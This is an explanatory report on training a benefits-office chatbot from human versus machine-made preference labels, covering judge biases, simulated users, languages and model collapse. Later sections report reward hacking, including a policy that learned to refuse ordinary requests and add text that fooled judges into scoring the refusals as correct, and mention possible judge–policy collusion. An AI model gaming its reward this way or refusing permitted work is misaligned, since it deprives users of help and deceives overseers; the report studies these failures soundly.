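In *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested machine-made pairs on medicine, Chinese law and general tasks. Their method starts with a written standard, such as a provision from a statute. The model DeepSeek-V3.2 invents questions where the standard might matter, and several models answer them. DeepSeek then scores each answer twice, once for whether it meets the standard and once for overall quality without seeing the standard.

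The method keeps a question only if meeting the standard tends to improve overall quality. It then favours pairs in which the answers differ mainly in how well they meet the standard, so the chatbot is less likely to learn an irrelevant difference such as length. The method produced 6,000 pairs from about 2,000 legal provisions.

The table compares these pairs with 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3, using Qwen3 8B as the policy. Higher scores are better.

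| Test | Before training | HelpSteer3 | Machine-made pairs | Number of machine-made pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval, strict) | 82.3 | 84.5 | 86.3 | 20,000 |
| General chat (AlpacaEval) | 57.0 | 66.5 | 68.6 | 20,000 |
| Creative writing | 59.0 | 59.0 | 74.5 | 20,000 |
| Medicine (HealthBench) | 41.5 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 2,000 |
| Law (PLawBench) | 41.3 | 44.9 | 47.9 | 6,000 |
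| Law (MSLR) | 55.6 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 6,000 |

The legal results are encouraging for the benefits office, which also has written rules and no ratings. On MSLR, training on general human preferences lowered the score by more than 10 points, while training on pairs based on the law raised it by 6. The pattern was the same for a larger model, Qwen3 14B.

Training on ready-made legal examples worked worse than either. After learning to imitate 10,000 of them, the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 26.4 on PLawBench and 31.4 on MSLR. Covering the right subject doesn't guarantee that a dataset will help the office.

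But HelpSteer3 is a general-purpose dataset, so the legal tests mostly compare relevant data with irrelevant data. Lawyers' labels on the same legal pairs might have worked better than the machine's. The general machine-made pairs also depended on people, because Wang and colleagues extracted their standards from HelpSteer3. They trained each model only once, so the 0.1-point difference in medicine is meaningless. They describe the human dataset as a practical reference point, not a controlled comparison.

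The office would learn more by having caseworkers and a judge label the same pairs, training a chatbot on each set of labels, and asking other caseworkers to compare the two chatbots. None of the experiments above did this with specialists. Lee and colleagues, whose results are among the strongest evidence for machine feedback, still recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

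## Which users, languages and subjects does each kind of feedback cover?

A large set of labels can still have gaps that more labels from the same source won't fill. The prompts may leave out things that users ask, or the raters may have different preferences from the users. The human raters and the models giving feedback may also both lack the knowledge to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Questions from real and simulated users

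*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), the source of the earlier example about the South African president, contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 chatbots. Background made some difference to what people asked. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region did. But people from different backgrounds often asked about similar things. In 84% of small clusters of similar prompts, the participants were at least as varied as a random sample would be.

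A new service has no such pool, but a model can invent questions for it. The model can write them from documents such as the office's rulebook, as described earlier, or take a few real questions and write more like them. Developers can also create a simulated user by describing a person, called a persona, and having the model play that person in a conversation with the chatbot.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with the people they were meant to imitate. They invited 530 PRISM participants back to talk to four chatbots, then had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. Its instructions included the person's demographic details, values and wishes for how a chatbot should behave.

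GPT-4o chose different topics. It favoured familiar policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while only the real participants brought up abortion, British immigration or news from after GPT-4o's training. The simulated users also resembled each other much more than the real ones did, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing. Another model scored both groups' messages from 1 to 10:

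| Trait | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, informal writing | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Flattering or agreeing with the chatbot | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Repeating details from their profile | 1.4 | 3.6 |

GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues note that better simulation methods exist. Still, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found similar faults when it compared 451 people with 31 simulators. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than people did.

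Developers can make user simulators more realistic by training them on real users' messages (*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, 2026), but a service that hasn't launched has no such messages. Data from another service may not be enough. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones in 1,000 conversations from 16 kinds of chatbot service, and the simulators missed some behaviour specific to particular services.

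A test in which every simulated client writes the same tidy English can also miss unfair treatment. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) used real PRISM conversations to test several high-stakes applications, and in every one the models' answers varied with signs of identity in the user's writing.

Invented questions are most useful for situations that real users rarely raise. The benefits office might wait a year for a question from a grandparent who does seasonal work and has taken in a grandchild. A model could write 50 versions of that question in an afternoon, and a judge could label the answers. A few real messages would help the model imitate how clients write.

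### How much do people's preferences differ?

PRISM participants scored up to four chatbots' answers to each opening prompt. Kirk and colleagues used these scores to rank the 21 chatbots overall and within different groups. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings. Rankings also varied by topic. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects and badly in ordinary ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

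No chatbot suited everyone. In the US sample, the most popular one was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it was an option.

Kirk and colleagues also tested how well a few people can choose a chatbot for everyone. They drew random groups of 10 to 100 people, let each group pick its favourite, and checked how the wider population had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a chatbot that other people liked less. In the US sample, groups of 100 men chose worse for the population than mixed groups of 100. Groups of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better than mixed groups for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't white.

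This is a problem for human ratings in any small organisation. Three caseworkers are a much smaller group than any of these, and they aren't clients. PRISM's coverage is also limited, since its participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Another open dataset, Community Alignment, includes several languages. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used the English part, 26,521 conversations with 1,220 people in India and the United States.

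A small team can start with one chatbot for everyone, even when users' preferences differ, as long as it checks the results for each group. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on everyone's PRISM ratings together and another that adapted to each person. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the shared version 4.3 points above the original model and the personal version 5.8 points above it. Much of the shared version's gain over the original came from its longer answers, but there was no sign that pooling varied preferences had made it worse.

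### Can a judge reproduce a group's preferences?

In PRISM-X, GPT-4o also ranked the four chatbots on each participant's behalf. Its overall results had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the human ones, but it did much worse for individuals. It picked a participant's favourite chatbot 40% of the time after reading that participant's conversations and 32% of the time after holding its own, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants weren't fully consistent themselves, and gave their top-ranked chatbot their highest score only 69% of the time.

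A judge like this might show which chatbot most users will prefer, but it's a poor guide to what one client wants. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models with 971 annotators to find out how well judges match groups. The annotators had rated emails for politeness, tweets for intimacy and Reddit comments for offensiveness, each on a five-point scale.

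Averages can hide differences between groups. For one comment, two of four men chose the second point on the offensiveness scale and two chose the third. Of four women, two chose the first point, one the third and one the fifth. Both groups have the same average, but the women disagreed much more. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions of ratings:

$$s = 1 - \frac{|P_1 - Q_1| + |P_2 - Q_2| + |P_3 - Q_3| + |P_4 - Q_4|}{4}$$

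$P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares of ratings at point $k$ or below in the two distributions. The sum measures how far ratings would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The similarity $s$ ranges from 0, when the distributions are at opposite ends of the scale, to 1, when they are identical. For the men and women above, the four differences are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which gives a similarity of 1 − 1/4, or 0.75.

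The models generally matched white and college-educated annotators best. Among models trained to follow instructions, similarity was on average 0.047 higher for white than for Black annotators, equivalent to moving about 19% of the ratings by one point. The models matched men and women almost equally well.

Some prompts try to correct this by telling the judge whose view to take. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), for example, asks for a rating "based on your demographic characteristics". In Occhipinti and colleagues' tests, telling the judge whose view to take moved instruction-trained models' ratings slightly closer to those of white annotators and men but further from those of Black annotators, Asian annotators and women. The worst effect was on offensiveness ratings, where describing the rater as Black lowered similarity to Black annotators by 0.074.

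The models seemed to be following stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, women's average offensiveness rating was only 0.003 above the overall average, but describing the rater as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, 2026) likewise found that models simulating survey respondents produced differences between groups that real people didn't show.

These were ratings of short English texts, so the size of the effect may differ for chatbot answers. But the benefits office shouldn't assume that a judge told to "answer as a disabled client" will give the ratings that disabled clients would.

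### Languages with little online text

A judge may write a language fluently and still disagree with its speakers about which answers are good. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in English, French, Spanish, Norwegian, Hindi, Urdu and Yoruba. Native or near-native speakers had compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, with ties allowed.

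The five best AI judges agreed more with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.46) than with people (0.28). A kappa of 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed. Adding more judges therefore isn't a reliable check. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Surprisingly, the judges matched people best in Hindi, not English. This may be partly because judges tend to avoid ties, and people called only 2% of Hindi pairs a tie on overall quality. In Yoruba, people usually saw no difference in safety, but three of the judges almost always picked a winner and agreed with people only 6% of the time. The questions and answers varied between languages, so the results can't show how much of this is due to the language itself. Only one person labelled each pair before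 a review, so it's also unclear how often two people would have agreed.

Judges can also change their verdict when the same material appears in another language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured this with Fleiss's kappa, which extends the same statistic to more than two sets of labels. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge, but its highest score was only 0.54. A model trained specifically on many languages wasn't clearly better. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), the basic judge scored between 0.20 and 0.55 on six datasets.

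A judge can also be consistent without being right. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had a judge mark and categorise passages in AI-generated stories in five African languages. When the judge repeated the task, it chose the same category 76–91% of the time, but the passages it marked rarely matched exactly the ones people marked. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed passages and false alarms, it scored 0.08 in Hausa and 0.07 in Xhosa. People also disagreed considerably with each other on this task.

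Judges can do much better on simpler questions. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), native speakers of five Indian languages each reviewed 320 of a judge's labels, which recorded whether a chatbot had refused a request. Agreement was almost perfect except in Telugu, where the reviewer rejected 68 labels, 46 of them from just four prompts. The benefits office could probably trust a judge to check whether an answer in its second language names a form sooner than to assess the answer's tone.

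*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used language models as judges in multilingual work or in languages with little data. Twenty-three compared the judge with people or known answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. Eight did not check the judge directly, including three that judged answers in languages with little data. None of the 33 covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

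Open human data can help with some languages. Lambert lists Nvidia's HelpSteer collections as the largest recent human preference datasets released for models. One of them, HelpSteer3-Preference, has 40,476 pairs in 14 languages, includes written reasons for the choices, and has a licence that allows commercial use. Most of the world's languages aren't in the dataset.

Collecting a small set can be affordable if the right people are available. Mikhailov and colleagues paid annotators an average of $25 an hour, and each pair took about 12 minutes, including writing reasons for all five judgements. At that rate, 200 pairs would cost about $1,000 in wages.

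### Who can tell whether an answer is correct?

In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) separated knowledge of a language from knowledge of a subject. They asked chatbots 59 questions about subjects such as kinship, funerals and proverbs among the Igbo of southern Nigeria. An expert linguist and native speaker scored the answers from 0 to 2 on several qualities, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1,238 of the same answers.

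The two gave the same score for the quality of the Igbo 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83. They agreed far less on whether the cultural content was true, with a kappa below 0.12, because the judge often missed errors and scored answers much too high.

Most of the chatbots gave equally poor cultural explanations in English, so translation wasn't the main problem, and translating an answer before judging it probably wouldn't have helped. A multiple-choice test wouldn't have exposed the judge's weakness either. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97% of the time on the same questions, but only 26% of its own written explanations were fully correct.

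Gemini 2.0 Flash is now an old model, and the human scores came from one person. A newer judge, GPT-5.2, made the opposite error. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared its scores with those of native speakers on 100 samples of language-teaching answers in ten African languages. GPT-5.2 gave lower scores on most qualities, especially linguistic accuracy and teaching value. A team therefore can't assume that a model's scores are always too generous when correcting them.

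These results don't show how well judges match doctors, lawyers or benefits staff. The survey of multilingual judging lists medicine and law among the areas that need more study. In medicine, it may be unclear which expert the judge should match, since the three psychiatrists described earlier barely agreed with each other. In law, some questions depend on ordinary people's views. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with demographic groups on 25 questions about what is reasonable and found the models closer to some groups than others. But a judge that shares the public's sense of what is reasonable may still miss an answer that misstates the law.

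Answers about benefit rules should be easier to judge than answers about Igbo customs, because the office can give the judge the written rules. Much Igbo cultural knowledge is passed on orally, so the judge often has no written record to check. The same is true of a caseworker's knowledge that one local office always loses a certain form.

### What each source would miss at the benefits office

The table shows the likely gaps if the office relied on only one source of labels. The last two rows use the same judge but different questions.

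| Source | Questions it would miss | Preferences it would miss | Errors it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd raters | Those that depend on private details | Clients who don't do online work | Wrong income limits and deadlines |
| Caseworkers | Rare cases outside their small sample | Clients who find official wording confusing | Mistakes in the second language, unless they speak it |
| Judge with real questions | Situations that nobody has asked about yet | Groups whose views differ from the majority's | Breaches of rules that aren't in its prompt |
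| Judge with simulated questions | Vague, angry or fragmentary messages | Groups whose views differ from the majority's | Breaches of rules that aren't in its prompt |

Suppose a client writes only "they stopped my money again". A simulated client would probably name the benefit, give the date and thank the chatbot. A chatbot trained on simulated messages like that might never learn to ask which payment had stopped. A caseworker would recognise the problem, but might prefer a reply full of rulebook terms that the client doesn't understand.

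Only the two or three employees in the office who know both the rules and the second language can check those answers fully. They could focus on whether the answers state the rules correctly, while other speakers of the language judge whether the answers are clear and polite. A judge model could do the simple checks in both languages and label the invented rare cases, using rules a caseworker has chosen.

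Even the office's 240,000 real questions a year leave some people out. If the chatbot works poorly in the second language, people who speak that language may give up and phone instead, so the records will contain too few of their questions. The office could ask its telephone staff or a community group what those people want to know.

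## What goes wrong when a chatbot learns too much from synthetic preferences?

Manning's *Synthetic Data*, the publisher's overview of a chapter in Lambert's textbook, gives the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic preferences have low noise and high bias. More labels reduce the noise but not the bias, and training can make a small bias worse because the policy moves towards answers the judge overrates.

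### How many human labels is a biased judge worth?

Suppose the benefits office wants to know how often clients would prefer its new chatbot to its old one, and the true win rate is 50%. Each comparison is a win or a loss, which gives it a variance of 0.25. If the human raters are unbiased, the average of $n$ ratings has an expected squared error of $0.25/n$. A judge that is off by 5 percentage points has a squared error of 0.05², or 0.0025, on top of its own noise:

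$$\text{people: } \frac{0.25}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{judge: } 0.0025 + \frac{0.25}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of machine labels. The human error falls to 0.0025 at $n = 100$, so 100 human labels are as accurate as an unlimited number of machine labels. A thousand machine labels are as accurate as about 91 human ones, and another 19,000 raise that figure by less than nine. At the prices assumed earlier, 20,000 machine labels would cost the office $800 and 100 caseworker labels would cost $450.

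The answer depends heavily on the size of the bias:

| Judge's bias in the win rate | Human ratings with the same accuracy as unlimited machine labels |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 25 |
| 5 points | 100 |
| 2 points | 625 |
| 1 point | 2,500 |

A judge's net bias is how much its mistakes favour one chatbot over the other. A judge could disagree with people on 30% of pairs and still get the win rate right, if its mistakes favoured both chatbots equally. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) criticise public leaderboards for responding to bias by running ever more comparisons, which costs money and can't remove the bias.

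A hundred ratings are much less useful for training a reward model than for estimating a win rate, because a win rate is one number, whereas a reward model has to score any answer to any question. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the simplest reward model as a logistic regression on features that a language model extracts from each answer. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 features and Llama 7B has 4,096, and each feature needs its own weight. With 100 labels and 4,096 weights, many different sets of weights can fit every label and still score new answers differently. Pretraining makes some features much more useful than others, which reduces the number of labels needed, but 100 labels still leave most of the weights undetermined.

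The office therefore needs thousands of labels for training, most of them probably from a judge. Adding its 100 human labels to 20,000 machine ones would barely change the result, because they would make up 0.5% of the data. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, warn that simply mixing the two kinds of label doesn't generally correct a judge's bias and may reinforce it. They instead use the human labels to estimate the bias.

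### What judges favour

Some judges prefer long answers even when the extra length adds nothing. To separate length from quality, *Judging the Judges* (2026) had five judges compare an answer with a padded version of itself, and a complete answer with one cut short. All five could recognise the complete answer, but they differed on padding. On a scale where zero means no preference and positive scores favour the padded version, a Llama model scored +0.44 and Claude scored −0.12. A small team could run the padding test on its own judge with 50 answers.

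A chatbot can learn a preference for longer answers from the labels. When Geng and colleagues relabelled their small models' answers with GPT-4o, instead of assuming that the larger model's answer was better, the trained chatbot's answers became about 200 characters longer. They suspect this happened because GPT-4o favours longer answers.

Length controls can remove most of the increase in answer length, but they can also overcorrect. *BA-DPO* (2026) compared several on MultiPref, a dataset labelled by people. Ordinary DPO lengthened a small model's answers by 96 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model's by 68. The R-DPO variant removed 77–89% of the increase but left the models with a slight bias toward shorter answers. Another variant, SamPO, made answers even longer than ordinary DPO did.

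*One Bias After Another* (2026) found the same overcorrection in recent reward models. After developers curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, some of the models preferred a short wrong answer to a correct one. A chatbot for the benefits office could then leave out the appeal deadline. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds that correcting one bias can redirect training towards another. It does cite one success, a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality, which improved policies even when they were compared at the same answer length.

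Position bias is easier to contain. Norman and colleagues found almost none in Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Qwen 3 8B chose the same position about 69% of the time. If the order of the answers is random, position bias acts mostly as noise, because the policy can't control where its answer appears and so can't exploit the bias.

Discarding verdicts that change when the answers are swapped can still waste a lot of labels. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries reversed 24% of GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's when ties weren't allowed. A team that kept only DeepSeek's consistent verdicts would pay about twice as much for each usable label. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistent verdicts are often on close pairs, which matter least for ranking chatbots. But close pairs may matter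 more in training, since Wu found that wrong labels on the closest pairs did the most damage.

Judges also seem to favour their own answers, but some of this apparent bias arises because a judge that gets a question wrong will tend to approve the same wrong answer from any model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this by using similarly capable models as a baseline. Measured self-preference fell by almost 99% on MATH500, a mathematics test, but 7 of 11 models still significantly preferred their own answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even in judges that were only checking answers against a rubric's criteria, and it was stronger when they recognised an answer as their own.

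### How training amplifies a judge's mistakes

A judge can be right about nearly all of a chatbot's answers and still be a poor guide for training, because the formula for the best policy under the drift penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, whether or not the reward $r$ is deserved.

Suppose 1% of the benefits chatbot's answers contain a confident but empty phrase, and the judge scores these answers one point higher than the rest because it mistakes the phrase for expertise. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of such an answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the phrase would appear in 99.6% of answers. A caseworker who read 100 answers before training would have had a 37% chance of not seeing the phrase at all.

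Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 would keep the share at about 7%, but it would weaken the effect of deserved rewards just as much. Real training usually stops before it reaches this theoretical optimum, so stopping early is another protection.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored Qwen's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first, but the score from Claude peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

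The size of the gap proves little, because one judge may be stricter than the other, but a constant difference in strictness would not produce a falling score. Yang and colleagues blame generic criteria such as "well-organized", which a policy can satisfy on every question by opening with a bulleted summary. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) reliably reproduced reward hacking by planting known biases in a judge, which supports the idea that a judge's biases are enough to cause it.

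A better training judge makes false credit much less common. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examined the criteria that a policy had newly learned to satisfy according to the training judge, and counted a credit as false when three leading models all rejected it. In medicine, the share of false credits rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o mini as the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

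Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, and the most common was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement. The benefits office could avoid some of these errors by splitting "says when and how to report the new job" into two criteria.

Even the better judge couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. When other models compared whole answers without a rubric, they preferred the chatbot's answers from before training. After training, its answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

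### Which defences have worked?

A larger judge may only delay the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores as the truth and trained smaller judges to imitate them. The largest had 14 billion parameters, and its agreement with GPT-OSS-120B was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Policies trained with these judges generally earned the highest possible score from them, but their scores from GPT-OSS-120B eventually collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse, but neither the drift penalty nor machine-written rubrics prevented it. A judge that agreed closely with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed set of answers was therefore not necessarily safe to train against.

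Yang and colleagues tried leaving out a random 30–50% of the rubric criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would always work. This raised the stronger judge's late-training scores by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change.

The peak scores were similar with and without the missing criteria, so a team that stops training at the right moment may not need this method. The team can't find that moment from the training judge's score, because it keeps rising. They can run a second judge at intervals on only a few hundred answers, which makes an expensive model affordable. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also describes a signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt,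 and the team measures how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the best score from the three leading models.

Another option is a reward ensemble, in which a team trains several reward models and combines their scores, for example by using the lowest, so that a flawed answer scores highly only if every model overrates it. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists ensembles among the usual remedies for over-optimisation. They take more computing and can help only where the models make different mistakes. If one judge labelled all the training pairs, every reward model in the ensemble could learn that judge's preference for length.

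### Do several judges make different mistakes?

Often they don't. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 items. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the nine:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

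Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they always err together. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

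Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When all nine judges gave the same answer, it was still wrong 9% of the time. The results were similar on RewardBench, where the judges chose between chatbot answers. The majority vote was 92.7% accurate there, while the best single judge was 95.5% accurate.

*SynthAVE* (2026) had more success on a product-labelling task. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they still outperformed any individual judge. Adding a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt for the same model.

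A panel can be useful to a team with no human labels even if it never beats the best judge, because the team doesn't know which judge is best. Two or three models from different families would give some protection against choosing a bad one. In Kohli's figures, using more than five models adds very little.

### Judges related to the chatbot

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Preference Leakage* that a model acting as a judge can favour a chatbot that learned from a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the small ones against each other.

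The preference leakage score measures how much higher a small model's win rate is when its own teacher is the judge, relative to the average of the win rates the two teachers give it. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score is the average of this percentage and the equivalent one for Gemini's student.

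| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer was itself trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer was itself trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures are for GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral 7B as the student. The problem isn't universal, since the pair of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage. The leakage score was also much lower when the student learned from synthetic preferences (5.2% with DPO, where the large models only chose between answers) than when it imitated the large models' answers (23.6%).

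The judges could barely recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified the teacher 82% of the time. Style and format seem to account for much of the effect. Rewriting the answers to remove the teacher's style cut one pair's score from 17.5% to 9.0%, but helped less with another pair.

Telling the judge to be fair didn't work. On answers that people had already compared, the best fix was to measure the judge's bias on a separate set of examples and adjust its scores, which reduced a measure of its favouritism from 17.8 to 7.3. A small team that follows the earlier advice to imitate a strong model should test the result with a model from a different family.

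### Loss of variety

A model that learns from its own answers can lose the unusual ones. If one answer in 1,000 covers a rare situation, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing none that do. A new model trained only on a sample that missed the situation would be even less likely to cover it. In severe cases, successive models become repetitive and inaccurate, which researchers call model collapse.

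A judge can speed up the loss. Suppose half of the benefits chatbot's answers start with a direct reply and half with a sympathetic sentence, and the judge prefers the sympathetic version 60% of the time. In each round, the chatbot writes pairs of answers and learns to imitate the winners. If $p$ is the share of sympathetic openings, the next round's share is

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p) \times 0.6$$

The first term covers pairs in which both answers open that way, and the second covers mixed pairs. The share rises from 50% to 55% after one round, 74% after five and 89% after ten. The judge had only a mild preference, and clients may have liked both versions equally.

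Yang and colleagues saw their policy's answers become uniform and template-like late in a single training run, while the policies trained with randomly missing criteria kept more variety.

Manning's overview presents collapse as less of a threat. It attributes the danger to repeated training on unfiltered, repetitive output from one model. Developers can avoid these conditions by using several teacher models, removing duplicates, filtering for quality and mixing in human data. The overview reports no catastrophic collapse in modern training that takes these precautions, even though developers now use synthetic data at almost every stage. The success of models such as Tülu 3, which relied heavily on synthetic data, supports this.

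Given that record, one or two careful rounds of training are unlikely to cause collapse. They could still cause smaller losses. For example, a chatbot might handle ordinary questions well but give everyone the same opening paragraph. A small team may also find the precautions harder to follow than a large laboratory does, because it might have only one teacher model, a narrow subject and hardly any human-written answers.

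Filtering can remove duplicates and obvious errors, but a filter that uses the same judge will keep the answers that the judge overrates. The benefits office's 20,000 real questions a month are a better source of variety, even if a model writes and judges all the answers.

### When the same judge measures progress

Evaluation becomes circular when a team trains a chatbot against a judge and then uses the same judge's scores to decide whether the chatbot has improved. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, a team that relied on GPT-4o mini's scores would have kept training for hundreds of steps after the answers began to get worse.

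A separate model used as a judge can also favour longer answers. *BA-DPO* used one to score its 8-billion-parameter policies, and the training methods that produced longer answers scored higher. It is therefore unclear whether the lower-scoring methods gave worse answers or only shorter ones.

Liu, Yu and colleagues found a more extreme case. They also trained judges that reasoned before scoring, and these at first seemed to solve reward hacking, because the policies' scores rose with both the training judge and GPT-OSS-120B. When the researchers read the answers, they found that one policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that led judges to treat the refusal as correct. It did this in all 100 examples they inspected.

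The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a standard test with GPT-4.1 as judge, this policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The trick still worked on GPT-OSS-120B after its instructions were rewritten to warn about it. The policies needed roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps before their scores rose sharply, so a small team's shorter run might end before that happens. The judges are also older models, and current ones may be harder to fool.

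Anyone who read a single answer would have noticed the problem. Subtler faults take more reading, but the amount is manageable. If a fault appears in 10% of answers, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one faulty answer. The office could have a caseworker read 30 answers after every round of training, before looking at the judge's scores.

### When people and judges make the same mistake

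Human ratings can't reveal a bias that people share with the judge. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that both human annotators and reward models prefer longer answers even when quality is the same. If caseworkers and the judge both overrate long answers by 5 points, their win rates will match and the judge will appear unbiased. The calculation at the start of this section favoured human ratings because it assumed the raters were unbiased.

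Dung and Mai (2025) make a broader version of this argument about highly capable AI in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They consider seven general conditions under which a safety method might fail, and conclude that five apply to both RLHF and RLAIF. One of the five is that judging an answer is no easier than producing it. With RLAIF, the judge and the policy might also collude. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and it is based on reasoning rather than experiments.

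The point about combining safeguards also applies to ordinary chatbots. Suppose a caseworker and a judge each miss 10% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of wrong answers get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 10% do, because the second check catches nothing new.

The office can make shared mistakes less likely by basing the two checks on different information. For example, a caseworker could look up the current income limit before reading an answer.

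## Can a small deployment learn from its own users' reactions?

A small service can learn a lot by reading its users' reactions, but it will rarely collect enough thumbs or hearts to train on. Those ratings also show whether people liked an answer, not whether it was correct. Follow-up messages are much more common, but separating complaints from new questions takes work.

### What users leave behind

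Some reactions are deliberate, such as pressing a thumb, adding an emoji or writing a comment. Others are by-products of ordinary use, as when someone asks for a new answer, rephrases a question or keeps chatting. Most have more than one possible meaning, as these examples from the benefits chatbot show:

| Reaction | Likely meaning | Another possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | The answer helped | The answer was kind, or was good news |
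| Thumbs-down | The answer was wrong or unclear | The answer was correct but unwelcome |
| Asking for a new answer | The first one was poor | The client hopes for a better outcome |
| Repeating the question | The chatbot misunderstood | The client left something out the first time |
| Continuing to chat | The answer was useful | The answer was incomplete |
| Leaving | The client has what they need | The client gave up and phoned |

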